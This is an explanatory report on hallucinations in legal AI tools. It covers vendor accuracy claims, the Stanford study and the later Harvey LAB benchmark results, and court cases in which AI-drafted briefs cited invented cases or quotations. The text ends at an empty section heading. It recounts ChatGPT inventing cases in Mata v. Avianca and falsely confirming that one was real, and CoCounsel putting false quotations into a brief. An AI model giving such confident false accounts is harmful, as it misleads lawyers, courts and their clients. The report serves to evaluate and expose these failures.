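In 2023 Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, advertised that its CoCounsel product "does not make up facts, or 'hallucinate'". A Thomson Reuters official said the company avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". In February 2024 Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, said on a podcast that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". LawSites' *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) quotes the rest of the passage, in which Dahn said the company did not often see a made-up case name or statute. He may therefore have meant only invented sources, and not most of the errors described above.

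LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Its chief product officer, Jeffrey Pfeifer, told LawSites that "linked" meant the user could open the source through a hyperlink. If a citation had no link, the company had been unable to validate it. LexisNexis was therefore promising that the linked sources existed, but not that the sentences citing them were true.

In one answer, for example, Lexis+ AI described a new Missouri law that made unauthorised sleeping and camping on state-owned land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The case is real, so a link to it would satisfy the promise, but the answer did not mention that the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that decision. A lawyer who trusted the link could have advised a homeless client to plead guilty under a law that was no longer in force.

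Magesh and colleagues also mention a report that Lexis+ AI had cited cases "decided" in 2025, before that year had begun. If those citations carried links, the promise failed even in its narrow sense.

LexisNexis later used more careful wording: "our promise is not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free." By June 2026 it was also using "hallucination" more broadly than in its 2024 advertising. UNC Law Library reports that the company was preparing labels for court rulings that discuss AI errors, and that its list of hallucination types included a fictional holding attributed to a real case, an error the 2024 advertising had excluded.

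### How the Stanford study worked

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 questions of four types:

- 80 were general research questions, including some from bar exam preparation.
- 70 depended on the place or date, for example because courts disagreed or the law had recently changed.
- 22 contained a false premise. One asked for a case holding that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on someone's solar panels.
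- 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers registered the questions publicly before the test, so they could not later keep only the ones that made the tools fail. They reworded a few during the test, but leaving those out barely changed the results.

Team members graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as accurate, even if it was partial, when it was correct and cited sources that supported its main points. It was incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no sources for those points. Any false statement or misused source made it a hallucination. Another grader, working only from the written instructions, independently regraded 48 answers and agreed with the first grade 85% of the time. With that much disagreement, the hallucination rates could be off by several percentage points, but a measured rate of 17% could not really be close to zero.

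| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | just over 17% | nearly half |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows that when Ask Practical Law AI answered in full, it was wrong or wrongly sourced about half the time. Its overall rate of such answers is about as low as that of Lexis+ AI, mainly because it so often gave no usable answer.

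Westlaw's tool gave longer answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. Since a single false statement made the whole answer count as a hallucination, longer answers had more chances to fail. If errors were equally common per word and independent of each other, Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate would rise from 17% to about 26% at Westlaw's length. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap between the two tools' hallucination rates.

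The researchers also put the questions to GPT-4 without a database. It hallucinated more often than any of the three tools, so retrieval probably helped. The advantage was clearest for Lexis+ AI. The two Thomson Reuters products answered fewer questions than GPT-4, but the answers they did give were not significantly more trustworthy. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to GPT-4, because the researchers told it not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, which could have led it to make more false statements.

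### The dispute over the results

The first version of the study, in May 2024, did not include Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research because Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access. The researchers tested Ask Practical Law AI instead. Critics objected that this compared LexisNexis's main research product with a rival's collection of guides. Greg Lambert, a law firm's chief knowledge services officer, asked the Westlaw tool the Ginsburg question, and it correctly replied that she had not dissented. Thomson Reuters said Westlaw's tool was "the right tool for this work".

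The objection was fair, although the company had made the better comparison impossible. The company then gave the researchers access, and they ran the same questions on the Westlaw tool in late May. The tool answered accurately about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI, but it also hallucinated nearly twice as often, which made the company's claims about hallucination look worse.

Dahn replied that the company's own tests had found about 90% accuracy. Artificial Lawyer reported his reply on June 10 in *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). In Thomson Reuters' full statement, he says the tests used hundreds of real research questions, with two lawyers grading each answer and a more senior one settling disagreements. He suggested that the study had included types of question that customers rarely or never ask. He also pointed out that the tool's home page had warned since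 launch that the tool could produce inaccuracies and that lawyers should use it alongside other research.

Both sets of figures could be right. Suppose 80% of customers' questions are routine, with an error rate of 5%, and the other 20% are as hard as the Stanford questions, with an error rate of 33%. The overall error rate would then be about 11%. Magesh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often the tools fail in everyday use. They chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research on those, and only the vendors know what customers ask. But unusual questions cannot explain the whole result, since the tools also hallucinated on general questions like those in the bar exam.

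To support a claim of "90% accurate", a company needs a representative sample of questions, and Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions or grades. To refute a claim that a tool avoids hallucinations, a researcher needs only enough clear failures on reasonable questions, which the Stanford study provided. The company's figure leaves one answer in ten inaccurate, which is hard to reconcile with "nearly zero" hallucinations unless "hallucination" covers only invented sources. After the advertising had benefited from this ambiguity, Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, sensibly proposed speaking of "errors" instead, because people often define hallucination narrowly as fabrication.

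LexisNexis told LawSites that its own analysis showed a much lower rate of hallucination, that the researchers had used a wider definition, and that they had never contacted the company. It also released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, just after the researchers finished testing it. Meanwhile, it marketed the product with the headline *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses at More Than Three Times the Rate of Thomson Reuters Product*. This was true of the study's first version, which compared Lexis+ AI with Ask Practical Law AI. Against Westlaw's main tool, Lexis+ AI led by 65% to 42% in accurate responses.

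### Tests of newer products

The tools in the Stanford study by Magesh and colleagues are now more than two and a half years old, and Westlaw's appears to have run on GPT-4. Yet in June 2026 UNC Law Library still said that such systems hallucinate 17% to 33% of the time. No published test from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine the current Westlaw and Lexis products as broadly and rigorously as the Stanford study did. Neither platform was in the legal research results that Vals AI published in October 2025.

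*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI features that Westlaw and Lexis sell for one specialised task, comparing the laws of all 50 states. LexisNexis had advertised that such surveys once took weeks and now took minutes. The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, such as whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from a person's unemployment benefits. The answers came from a survey that government lawyers spend more than six months compiling each year.

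Westlaw's feature matched the survey on 58% of questions and Lexis's on 64%. Westlaw's answered "yes" too often. It found 91% of the laws that existed, but only half of its "yes" answers were right. On the food stamp question, it answered "yes" for 21 states where the survey recorded "no", and only one of them had such a law. In some cases it had found a law about deducting child support instead. Lexis's feature found only 29% of the laws, though 69% of its "yes" answers were right. When the researchers repeated 24 of the questions on Lexis's feature for three states at a time instead of all 50, half of its answers changed, and its accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

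Several of the researchers had also helped build STARA, a rival research system that scored 83%. When they checked its apparent errors against the statutes, they found that the government lawyers had missed 135 provisions, and STARA's score rose to 92%. They did not recheck the commercial products as thoroughly, so the 92% is not comparable with the other scores. But in a sample of 47 disputed "yes" answers from Westlaw, the statutes supported only five, so a full recheck would probably not have improved its result much. Westlaw also limited the researchers, like its customers, to 300 characters per question, which forced them to cut the background they gave it.

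These scores show that the advertised speed did not come with reliable answers, but they can't show how often Westlaw or Lexis would mislead a lawyer asking about one state. Surveys of all 50 states are an extreme case of research across jurisdictions. Vals AI found that scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction than on other questions, and only ChatGPT was unaffected.

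Current tools probably misread sources less often than those of 2024 because language models are much better, but how far the rate has fallen is unknown. Better models should help most with the reasoning errors that dominated Westlaw's results, and may help less when the search finds the wrong document. The problem has not disappeared. *"Hallucinations" by West's CoCounsel?* (Berman, 2026) describes *United States v. Farris*, in which a brief drafted partly with CoCounsel attributed quotations to real authorities that did not contain them.

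### A test of whether the law supports the answer

*Position* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026), a paper for a machine learning conference, proposes a more precise standard than "hallucination-free". The standard is to check each important legal statement in an answer for "legal warrant", which a statement has if the authority behind it meets five conditions. For each condition, at least one tool in the Stanford study failed to meet it.

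| Condition | A failure that Magesh and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| The authority exists | Westlaw's tool cited a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist |
| It applies to this situation | Lexis+ AI answered a question about a bankruptcy deadline with a case about tax court deadlines |
| It is current | Ask Practical Law AI applied a test for abortion laws that the Supreme Court had abandoned in 2022 |
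| It has the legal status claimed | Westlaw's tool presented a company's announcement about its users' property rights as a court's ruling |
| It supports the statement | Lexis+ AI cited a Nevada court for a rule about appeals that the court never stated |

Their example is a person who has lost a federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether the deadline to appeal is 30 days. A tool could answer "yes" and accurately cite a real rule that sets a 30-day deadline for civil appeals, but the deadline is 60 days when a federal agency is a party. This error would only make the person hurry needlessly, but telling someone who had sued a private company that they had 60 days could make them lose their chance to appeal.

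Only statements that could change what the user does, such as those about deadlines, rights or remedies, need this check. Graders would separately judge whether the system should have answered, asked for missing facts, given a warning or declined, so a tool could not score well by refusing most questions. An answer that presented an unsupported deadline as settled law would get no credit for this part, however helpful the rest of the answer was.

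Separate scores would make advertising easier to check. A company could truthfully report that 100% of its citations exist, but it would also have to report how many support the text. The Stanford study recorded some of this detail, but an invented rule and a slightly misread case count equally as failures in its headline rate.

The main obstacle is cost, because legally trained reviewers would have to identify the important statements in each answer and compare them with the law as it stood on a fixed date. Taranukhin and Shwartz would let a language model suggest grades, but they want experts to confirm the high-risk ones because automated graders can make the same mistakes as the tools. So far they have tried the method only on 18 short answers they wrote themselves, containing 42 pairs of a statement and its authority. The trial showed that an answer can cite a real, relevant source and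 still fail, but they designed the questions to produce such cases. Nobody has yet published warrant scores for a commercial product, and it is unclear how well independent lawyers would agree on them.

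## Scoring whole legal tasks instead of single points

Checking an answer statement by statement shows where it went wrong, but a lawyer who delegates a whole task also needs to know whether the document leaves anything out. In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published a test that gives credit for a task only if the work meets every requirement, so in one task a memo that meets 56 of the 57 requirements scores zero.

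### A partner's request and a folder of documents

Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) tests agents, language models that work through a job in many steps by opening files, running searches and writing documents. Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) introduced it in *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark*. The first version had 1,250 tasks in 24 areas of law, with more than 75,000 grading points. Harvey's team started from real client matters and broke them into jobs that a partner would give a junior lawyer. The agent gets a request of about 50 words and a folder of client files, some of them irrelevant, and has to produce a document that a partner could review.

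One task concerns the fictional $458 million purchase of Crestview Software Solutions. The agent must find the clauses in Crestview's contracts that a change of owner triggers, judge how much they threaten the deal, and write a memo for the deal team and the board. The folder holds eight important contracts and other papers, such as an annual report. Harvey planted nine legal issues in these files and wrote 57 grading points about them. A simple point is whether the memo says that one licence stops being exclusive after the sale, and a harder one is whether it works out the total financial exposure across the contracts.

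Language models grade the work, marking each point as met or not met. The criterion pass rate is the average share of points an agent's work meets. Harvey's main score is the all-pass rate, the share of tasks on which the work meets every point. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks is not 80% useful, because a missing risk could change the economics of the deal or be discovered after it closes. In June Harvey added 500 tasks on companies' own contracts. In *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) called scores on single points useful, but said the all-pass rate was the best way to identify agents "not ready for autonomous legal work".

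Harvey has a commercial interest in LAB. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) points out that Harvey, a vendor valued at $11 billion, decided what counts as good legal work. For years Harvey's product sent customers' work to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Harvey's first in-house model for legal work is here*. Harvey concluded from its first LAB results that no single model is enough and that the best systems will combine several, a conclusion that favours such a product. But Harvey published the tasks and grading points, so outsiders can check them.

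### From 7% to 27% in six months

The first scores were very low. In *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*, Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) reported on May 26 that the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, had passed 7.1% of a separate set of private tasks, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had passed 2.1%. Each task took Opus 4.7 about 22 minutes and cost about $51.

On June 9 Harvey announced a score of 13.3% for Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, in a post carried by Backlist's *@harvey* (2026). A month later the testing company Artificial Analysis published results from its own version of the benchmark in *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026). Fable 5 led, passing 14.2% of tasks and earning 93.6% of points. Thirteen of the 28 models passed no tasks.

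As of November 19, Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed 27.1% of tasks and 96.3% of points, according to Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). Meta's Muse Ember came second with 25.0% of tasks, and cost 12 cents per task against Argon's $10.55. The benchmark has 120 tasks, so the gap between the two models is only two or three tasks. According to *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a similar benchmark for spreadsheet work, the standard error from having few tasks is at most the square root of p(1 − p)/n, where p is the score and n the number of tasks. For Argon that is about 4 percentage points, so the test does not show which model is better.

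The newest results, from early December, are in Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which uses a stricter scoring rule. Astra for Law 6.2 leads with 20.8% of tasks and 94.4% of points. Riley (2026) describes this line of OpenAI models in *OpenAI launches Astra for Law, a GPT-6 configuration for legal research*. The highest score on another leaderboard, Mercor's *Harvey LAB*, is 27.4%.

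The rise from 7.1% to 27.1% overstates the models' progress, because the test changed as well. Before the November results, Harvey removed 17 grading points that no agent could have met and replaced a source document that did not match its task. One impossible point makes a whole task impossible to pass, so if each of the 17 belonged to a different task, no model could have passed more than 103 of the 120 tasks before the correction.

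Vals AI and Harvey also changed the harness, the software that gives the model its files and tools. The old harness ended an attempt when the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle, while the new one condenses the earlier text so the model can continue. The new harness also sends a reminder to a model that stops without marking its work as finished. To calculate the criterion pass rate, Vals AI used to count a point only if both AI graders accepted it, but it now averages their results, which gives a higher figure.

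Scores from a single version of the test are safer to compare. Vals AI reran every model for the November version, on which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September, passed 7.1% of tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra, from November, passed 16.3%. In Artificial Analysis' current version, the same two models passed 8.6% and 15.0%. The progress is therefore real and fast, although the May and November figures don't show its exact size.

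The high scores on single points also depend on how much the agent has to read. LAB now includes diligence tasks, in which an agent checks a company's papers for risks before a purchase. One task can involve 80 million tokens (words or parts of words). When Harvey announced its own model later in 2026, it reported that no standard model or coding agent had met more than 43.8% of the points on these tasks. Harvey's best experimental system reached 60.1%.

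### What 96.3% per point predicts

The gap between meeting 96.3% of the points and passing only 27.1% of the tasks arises in the same way as the gap between accuracy per clause and accuracy per contract. The original 75,000 points and 1,250 tasks average about 60 points per task. If errors are independent, the share of tasks passed is the share of points met raised to the 60th power.

| Points met | Tasks passed, with 60 independent points each |
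|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% |
| 95% | 5% |
| 96.3% | 10% |
| 98.9% | about 50% |
| 99.9% | 94% |

To pass half the tasks under these assumptions, an agent would have to cut its errors from 3.7% of points to about 1.1%. Improving from 90% to 95% of points correct would halve the errors but hardly change the all-pass rate. A buyer who follows only the all-pass rate could miss a lot of progress and then be surprised by a sudden jump.

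Argon passed 27% of tasks, nearly three times the 10% in the table. The most likely reason is that errors cluster. In the Crestview task, each legal issue accounts for four to nine points, so an agent that overlooks one contract may lose several points at once. Some tasks are also harder than others. When errors are concentrated in a few tasks, more of the other tasks have none. With 60 points per task, Argon missed an average of about 2.2 points per task. All of these misses were in the 73% of tasks it failed, where it missed about three points on average.

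Differences in list length could produce a similar effect without any clustering. *RRSI* (2026), which used 160 LAB tasks to test a way of improving agents, reports between 20 and 100 points per task. In the extreme case, half the tasks would have 20 points and half would have 100. If errors were independent, an agent that met 96.3% of points would then pass 47% of the short tasks and 2% of the long ones, or about 25% overall, which is close to Argon's score.

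Real lists probably vary less than that, so differences in length are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Astra for Law's result also suggests this. The model earned 94.4% of points. At that rate, the calculation predicts that it would pass 3% of tasks if all lists were the same length and 16% with the extreme mix, but it passed 20.8% even under a stricter rule.

### How the better agents worked

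Harvey's researchers also looked for habits that went with success. They recorded whether an agent was reading, searching, running code, writing, checking or editing at each step, then compared the all-pass rates of attempts with and without certain patterns. Agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 percentage points higher on average, while those that submitted a draft without checking it afterwards scored 1.2 points lower. Reading more than 90% of the files before drafting went with a rate 0.4 points higher, and making five or more tool calls at once went with a rate 0.5 points lower.

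A difference of 1.5 points is large when the best model scores 7.1%, and the advice to check and revise is sensible regardless. But these are correlations across different models. Opus 4.7 revised its work more than the other models and also scored highest, so part of the apparent benefit of revising may come from using Opus 4.7. To separate the two, Harvey would have to run the same model on the same tasks with and without a revision step.

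### Problems with the all-pass rule

An all-pass score is very sensitive to grading mistakes. If an AI grader wrongly rejects one correct point in 200, a flawless document with 60 points will pass only 74% of the time. Wrongly accepted points raise the score. Vals AI uses two graders, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and averages their all-pass rates. Argon's 27.08% corresponds to 65 passes out of a possible 240 across both graders. Because 65 is odd, the graders must have disagreed about at least one task.

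Lists of points may also be a poor measure of overall quality, even when lawyers do the grading. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), from Stanford, Harvey and the data company Snorkel AI, tested this in *JudgmentBench* with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks from an older Harvey benchmark. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write excellent, good and intermediate answers to each task. The lawyers graded some answers against expert-written lists of points, and for other tasks they chose the better answer from each pair.

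The pairwise choices recovered the intended order far better than the lists did, averaging 0.908 against 0.150 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. On about three-quarters of individual points, better and worse answers got the same mark. When GPT-5.4 graded with the lists, its rankings matched the lawyers' only weakly, at 0.200.

However, pairwise comparison may reward length too much. The better answers were usually longer, and a follow-up test linked about two-thirds of the lawyers' preference for them to length. Some of that preference may be fair, since a thorough legal answer often needs more words. The older lists also gave partial credit and deducted points for faults, so the results do not apply directly to LAB, but they do show that a list written by experts can fail to separate better legal work from worse.

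The all-pass rule treats every point as equally important. LAB's points cover formatting as well as deadlines and dollar amounts, so a memo can fail for poor formatting just as it can for overlooking a contract. Harvey's argument about the missing risk justifies failing a memo for the overlooked contract, but not for the formatting. A fairer rule might require every point that could change the client's decision and give partial credit for the rest, although lawyers would then have to agree on which points could change the decision.

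The published LAB results also don't include a score for lawyers, whereas Vals AI's 2025 research report did. A lawyer who met 98% of the points, with independent errors, would pass only about 30% of tasks, barely more than Argon. Lawyers might do much better or much worse. *Introducing BigLaw Bench Arena* describes how Harvey has lawyers compare work by AI systems, and sometimes by people, but the tasks are different and the lawyers judge which work they prefer. Until lawyers do the LAB tasks under the same rules, we can't tell from the 27.1% figure how far agents are from professional standards.

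A draft can also be useful without being complete. Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey + Legora on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026) argues that agents need not reach 99.9%, because their work is already very useful under an experienced lawyer's supervision. The draft's usefulness depends on which points the agent misses, since a reviewer can catch visible errors much more easily than omissions. An agent that misses three points in 60 could save the reviewer hours if it only got some totals wrong, but very little time if it overlooked a contract.

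Harvey has used a much lower pass mark elsewhere. According to Blockchain News, it found in a legal research benchmark that answers became unhelpful when they met less than 60% of the points. The pass mark can greatly affect the reported score. In *EverydayBench* (2026), a test of agents on ordinary digital work, raising the pass mark from 75% to 95% cut the share of successful attempts from 54% to 7%, but the ranking of the agents changed much less. All-pass scores may therefore be more useful for comparing agents than for judging how much of a lawyer's work they can do.

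### One benchmark, several scores

Even the ranking can change when testers apply different rules. In July the differences were small. Harvey scored Fable 5 at 13.3% and Artificial Analysis scored it at 14.2%, a difference of about one task in 120. Artificial Analysis has since added a check for hallucinations, because Harvey's studies found that they strongly affect which documents lawyers prefer. Three AI graders now compare each document with the source files, and a task scores zero if the document contains a false statement that would materially mislead the reader. The table compares the all-pass rates of six models that appear on both leaderboards.

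| Model | Vals AI | Artificial Analysis | Misleading statements per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder Full (Meta) | 23.3% | 13.1% | 0.62 |
| Qwen4 Max (Alibaba) | 21.3% | 9.4% | 0.36 |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 18.3% | 9.4% | 0.74 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 16.3% | 15.0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.1% | 8.6% | 0.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 5.0% | 7.2% | 0.75 |

Muse Wonder Full is well ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on Vals AI's leaderboard but behind it on Artificial Analysis's. The hallucination check probably explains much of the reversal. A list of points mainly tests whether the required content is present, so an agent can meet nearly all the points and still add false statements. Another Meta model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 96.0% of the points but averaged 1.68 misleading statements per task and passed only 8.9% of tasks. A law firm would have good reason to prefer Astra for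 Law, which met slightly fewer points but averaged only 0.03 misleading statements per task.

Fable 5.2 does not fit this pattern, since it scored higher on Artificial Analysis' leaderboard despite making many misleading statements. Other differences between the tests must matter too. When Artificial Analysis launched its version, it used its own harness, left out Harvey's scripts for producing Word and PowerPoint files, and required the exact filename given in the task. A company that advertises a LAB score should therefore name the tester and the version.

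Comparisons are harder still when the benchmark's author is also a competitor. Harvey built its own model, Tenet, by training the Chinese model Kimi K3 on about 1,750 tasks structured like those in LAB, with an extra reward for meeting every point in a task. It reported that Tenet passed almost twice as many of the private LAB tasks as Kimi K3, a gain of 9 percentage points. But Harvey ran Tenet itself, with a small addition to the standard harness, and took the scores for other developers' models from Vals AI. On another benchmark, Harvey's harness alone raised Kimi K3's score from 58.8% to 67.5%, so some of the gain on LAB could come from the test conditions. Harvey also reports that Tenet did substantially better than Kimi K3 on a contract negotiation test it had not seen in training, which is evidence that the training itself helped.

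### Lawyers as judges of the whole document

Thomson Reuters, which competes with Harvey, has a benchmark called CoCoBench that combines automatic checks with reviews by experienced attorneys, who assess whether the finished document is correct, complete, readable and fit for professional use. In one task, a client has received a complaint accusing it of breaking competition law and wants to know its possible defences. The agent gets only the complaint and has to research the law itself. In LAB, by contrast, the folder contains the materials the agent needs, and Vals AI switches off internet access.

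In August 2026, Alexander reported an evaluation of CoCounsel on 50 tasks that would have taken a lawyer an estimated six hours each on average. CoCounsel finished every task in less than eight minutes. On nearly 40% of the tasks, the attorneys judged its work stronger than an expert's reference answer. That result is impressive if the reference answers were good, and LAB lacks this kind of comparison with human work.

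CoCounsel's work was no better than the expert's on more than 60% of the tasks. The announcement does not report how many of those documents were about as good, worse or unusable. A law firm would need that breakdown before deciding how closely to review the output. The eight minutes, like LawGeex's 26 seconds, do not include the time for that review.

Alexander criticises tests that rely only on yes-or-no points, because they can give the same credit to a memo that states a legal rule and one that applies it to the facts. This is a fair objection to crude lists, but a well-written point can require the memo to apply the rule. He also warns that such tests can miss unsupported citations like those in the Stanford study. Attorneys can catch these citations, but attorneys' judgments are harder to reproduce. In the JudgmentBench study, when choosing between two quality levels, a lawyer agreed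 with the majority of the other lawyers only 66% of the time, although they had usually read different versions of the answers.

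## How invented citations reach courts, and what the sanctions show

When a lawyer files AI-drafted work without checking it, the opponent and the judge are the next people who can catch the mistakes. The first famous case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in New York in 2023. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, saying that a serving cart injured his knee during a flight, and Avianca replied that he had sued too late. One of his lawyers used ChatGPT to look for decisions that would excuse the delay. The resulting brief cited seven cases that did not exist, as the appeals judge Elrod (2026) recounts in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*. One of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, included the name of a real judge who had supposedly helped decide it.

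Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases, so the court ordered Mata's lawyers to produce them. They filed what looked like extracts from the decisions, but ChatGPT had written those too. One of Mata's lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it had answered yes. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, he found that the two lawyers had acted in bad faith, citing their "conscious avoidance" and false statements to the court.

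eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) points to a similar ruling eight days before *Mata*, about fake citations in a filing by a self-represented litigant (one without a lawyer).

A language model can produce a convincing case name, volume and page number because it has learned from many real ones. Judge Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, quotes other courts' observation that a model is more likely to invent citations when little or no real authority supports what the user wants to say. Invented citations may therefore appear most often where a party's argument is weakest.

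### One false quotation in a criminal appeal

The best-documented example of how such an error reaches a court is *United States v. Farris* (2026), a case in the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee. John Farris had pleaded guilty in a drug-trafficking case. The trial judge found that he had played a leading role, which counted towards a longer sentence, and Farris appealed against that finding. Because he could not afford a lawyer, the court had appointed one at public expense.

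The lawyer's office had acquired CoCounsel, the AI product sold with Westlaw, in August 2025. The lawyer told a staff member to upload documents from the trial court and have CoCounsel write a first draft of the brief. He then spent six hours adding to the draft in the same file. At some point in this process, the brief came to include a statement that the Sixth Circuit had reversed a similar finding in an earlier case, *Washington*, because "simply facilitating the offense without exercising decision-making authority is insufficient".

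*Washington* is a real decision, but it does not contain the quotation, and the court in that case upheld the finding rather than reversing it. The lawyer filed the brief and later repeated the quotation in a second brief prepared the same way.

The judges became suspicious because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". When they checked the brief's authorities, they found three quotations that were not in the sources cited. They searched for similar wording elsewhere and found none, which made an innocent mix-up of two cases unlikely. On 23 February 2026 the court issued a show-cause order requiring the lawyer to explain why it should not punish him. He had to supply a copy of every authority he had cited and say who wrote the briefs, whether they had used AI, and how they had checked the citations.

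The lawyer admitted everything, saying that he was unfamiliar with the program and had no disciplinary record in a 40-year career. On 3 April the court removed him from the case, refused to pay him for the appeal, and sent its opinion to the officials responsible for lawyers' discipline. The court credited his candour but, citing the Stanford study of legal research tools, said that lawyers must know how a tool can go wrong even when a trusted company sells it. His client, Farris, had to wait for a new lawyer to write new briefs.

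### When lawyers do not give a straight answer

Two other appellate opinions from early 2026 concern lawyers who responded very differently. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, identified 16 invented quotations and five other serious misstatements in one reply brief. The lawyer said she had relied on "publicly available versions of the cases". The judges checked the case summaries on the free websites she named and found none of the quotations. When asked directly, she admitted using AI but said she had used it only to organise her arguments and shorten paragraphs. The court did not believe her and fined her $2,500 in February. Judge Elrod wrote that the lawyer would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more open.

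The brief was part of an appeal against an order making a colleague and their firm pay about $33,000 for a badly investigated lawsuit. The court had already cancelled that order in January, so the lawyer's side won the appeal despite the invented quotations.

*Whiting* arose from an incident at a fireworks show in Athens, Tennessee. The city suggested in a footnote to its brief that some of the other side's citations were not genuine. The Sixth Circuit checked and found more than two dozen fake citations and misstatements of fact across three appeals. When the judges searched Westlaw for one supposed decision, *Berg v. Knox County*, they found only the brief that cited it.

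The two lawyers refused to say how they had prepared the briefs. They said the court's order was void because a clerk had signed it, and accused the judges of harassment. In March the court fined them $15,000 each and ordered them to pay the other side's legal fees and double its costs. Bush's reasons for such severe sanctions included the lawyers' defiance and earlier findings that both had been dishonest with courts.

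The court in *Whiting* never established that the lawyers had used AI, although the case is often cited as an AI case. The Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog notes that the court only hinted at AI use in its opinion. The errors resemble those in *Fletcher*. Both sets of briefs dealt with orders to pay legal fees, and both attributed invented quotations to the same real Supreme Court decision on that subject, *Fox v. Vice*. A lawyer who recognised the case name would have had no reason to doubt the citation until she looked for the quotation in the decision.

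### An imaginary authority in an English prosecution

In England the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) relied on a nonexistent case when deciding whether to prosecute a boy who was 11 at the time of the alleged offence and is now 14. In April 2026 a senior prosecutor reviewed the decision to charge him and recorded her reasons for continuing. Her record referred three times to a Court of Appeal decision called *R v J*. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) reports that when the boy's lawyers received the record in October, they discovered that *R v J* did not exist.

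After the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) cited a fictitious case in the High Court, the court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error had not affected the outcome. The CPS had made the same error in the High Court before, Rose (2026) reports in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*.

*The Guardian* understood that the false citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. If so, the prosecutor may never have chosen to use a chatbot. The error entered an internal record months before any judge saw it, and might have stayed there if the boy had not challenged the decision.

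### What the database contains

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and researcher who teaches in Paris, began collecting these decisions in *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. *AI Hallucination Cases* includes decisions in which the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, and some in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not the number of lawyers punished.

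| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 149 |
| Late December 2025 | 712 |
| 30 May 2026 | 1,522 |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 |
| 23 November 2026 | 2,334 |

The December figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). The newest figure comes from Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026), in the American Bar Association's journal.

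Of the entries in October, 1,492 were American. By Vaquill's count, 885 of those (59%) involved self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. A smaller British collection, the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), has a similar pattern, with 64% of its 100 entries involving self-represented litigants and 18% involving lawyers. The rest are mixed or unclear.

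Courts usually do not find out which tool produced the errors. Only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers list one. About half of these list ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 list a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis. The listed tools may not be typical, because a lawyer who used an expensive legal product may be more willing to mention it than one who used a free chatbot.

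Inventions are still the most common error. Among the 50 newest entries on Charlotin's page at the end of May 2026, 42 involve something made up, usually a court decision. In 28, someone misdescribed real law, and in 14, someone attributed false quotations to a real case. Many entries include more than one error, but only six consist entirely of false quotations or misdescriptions, as in *Farris*. Elrod wrote that the problem now often takes this form, which is harder to recognise. Its share here may be small partly because courts miss more of it.

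One of the 50, the California case *H. C. v. Contreras*, lists a judge as well as a lawyer among those responsible, so judges can evidently fail to catch false law too. The appeals court reversed the judgment.

### Which lawyers appear in it

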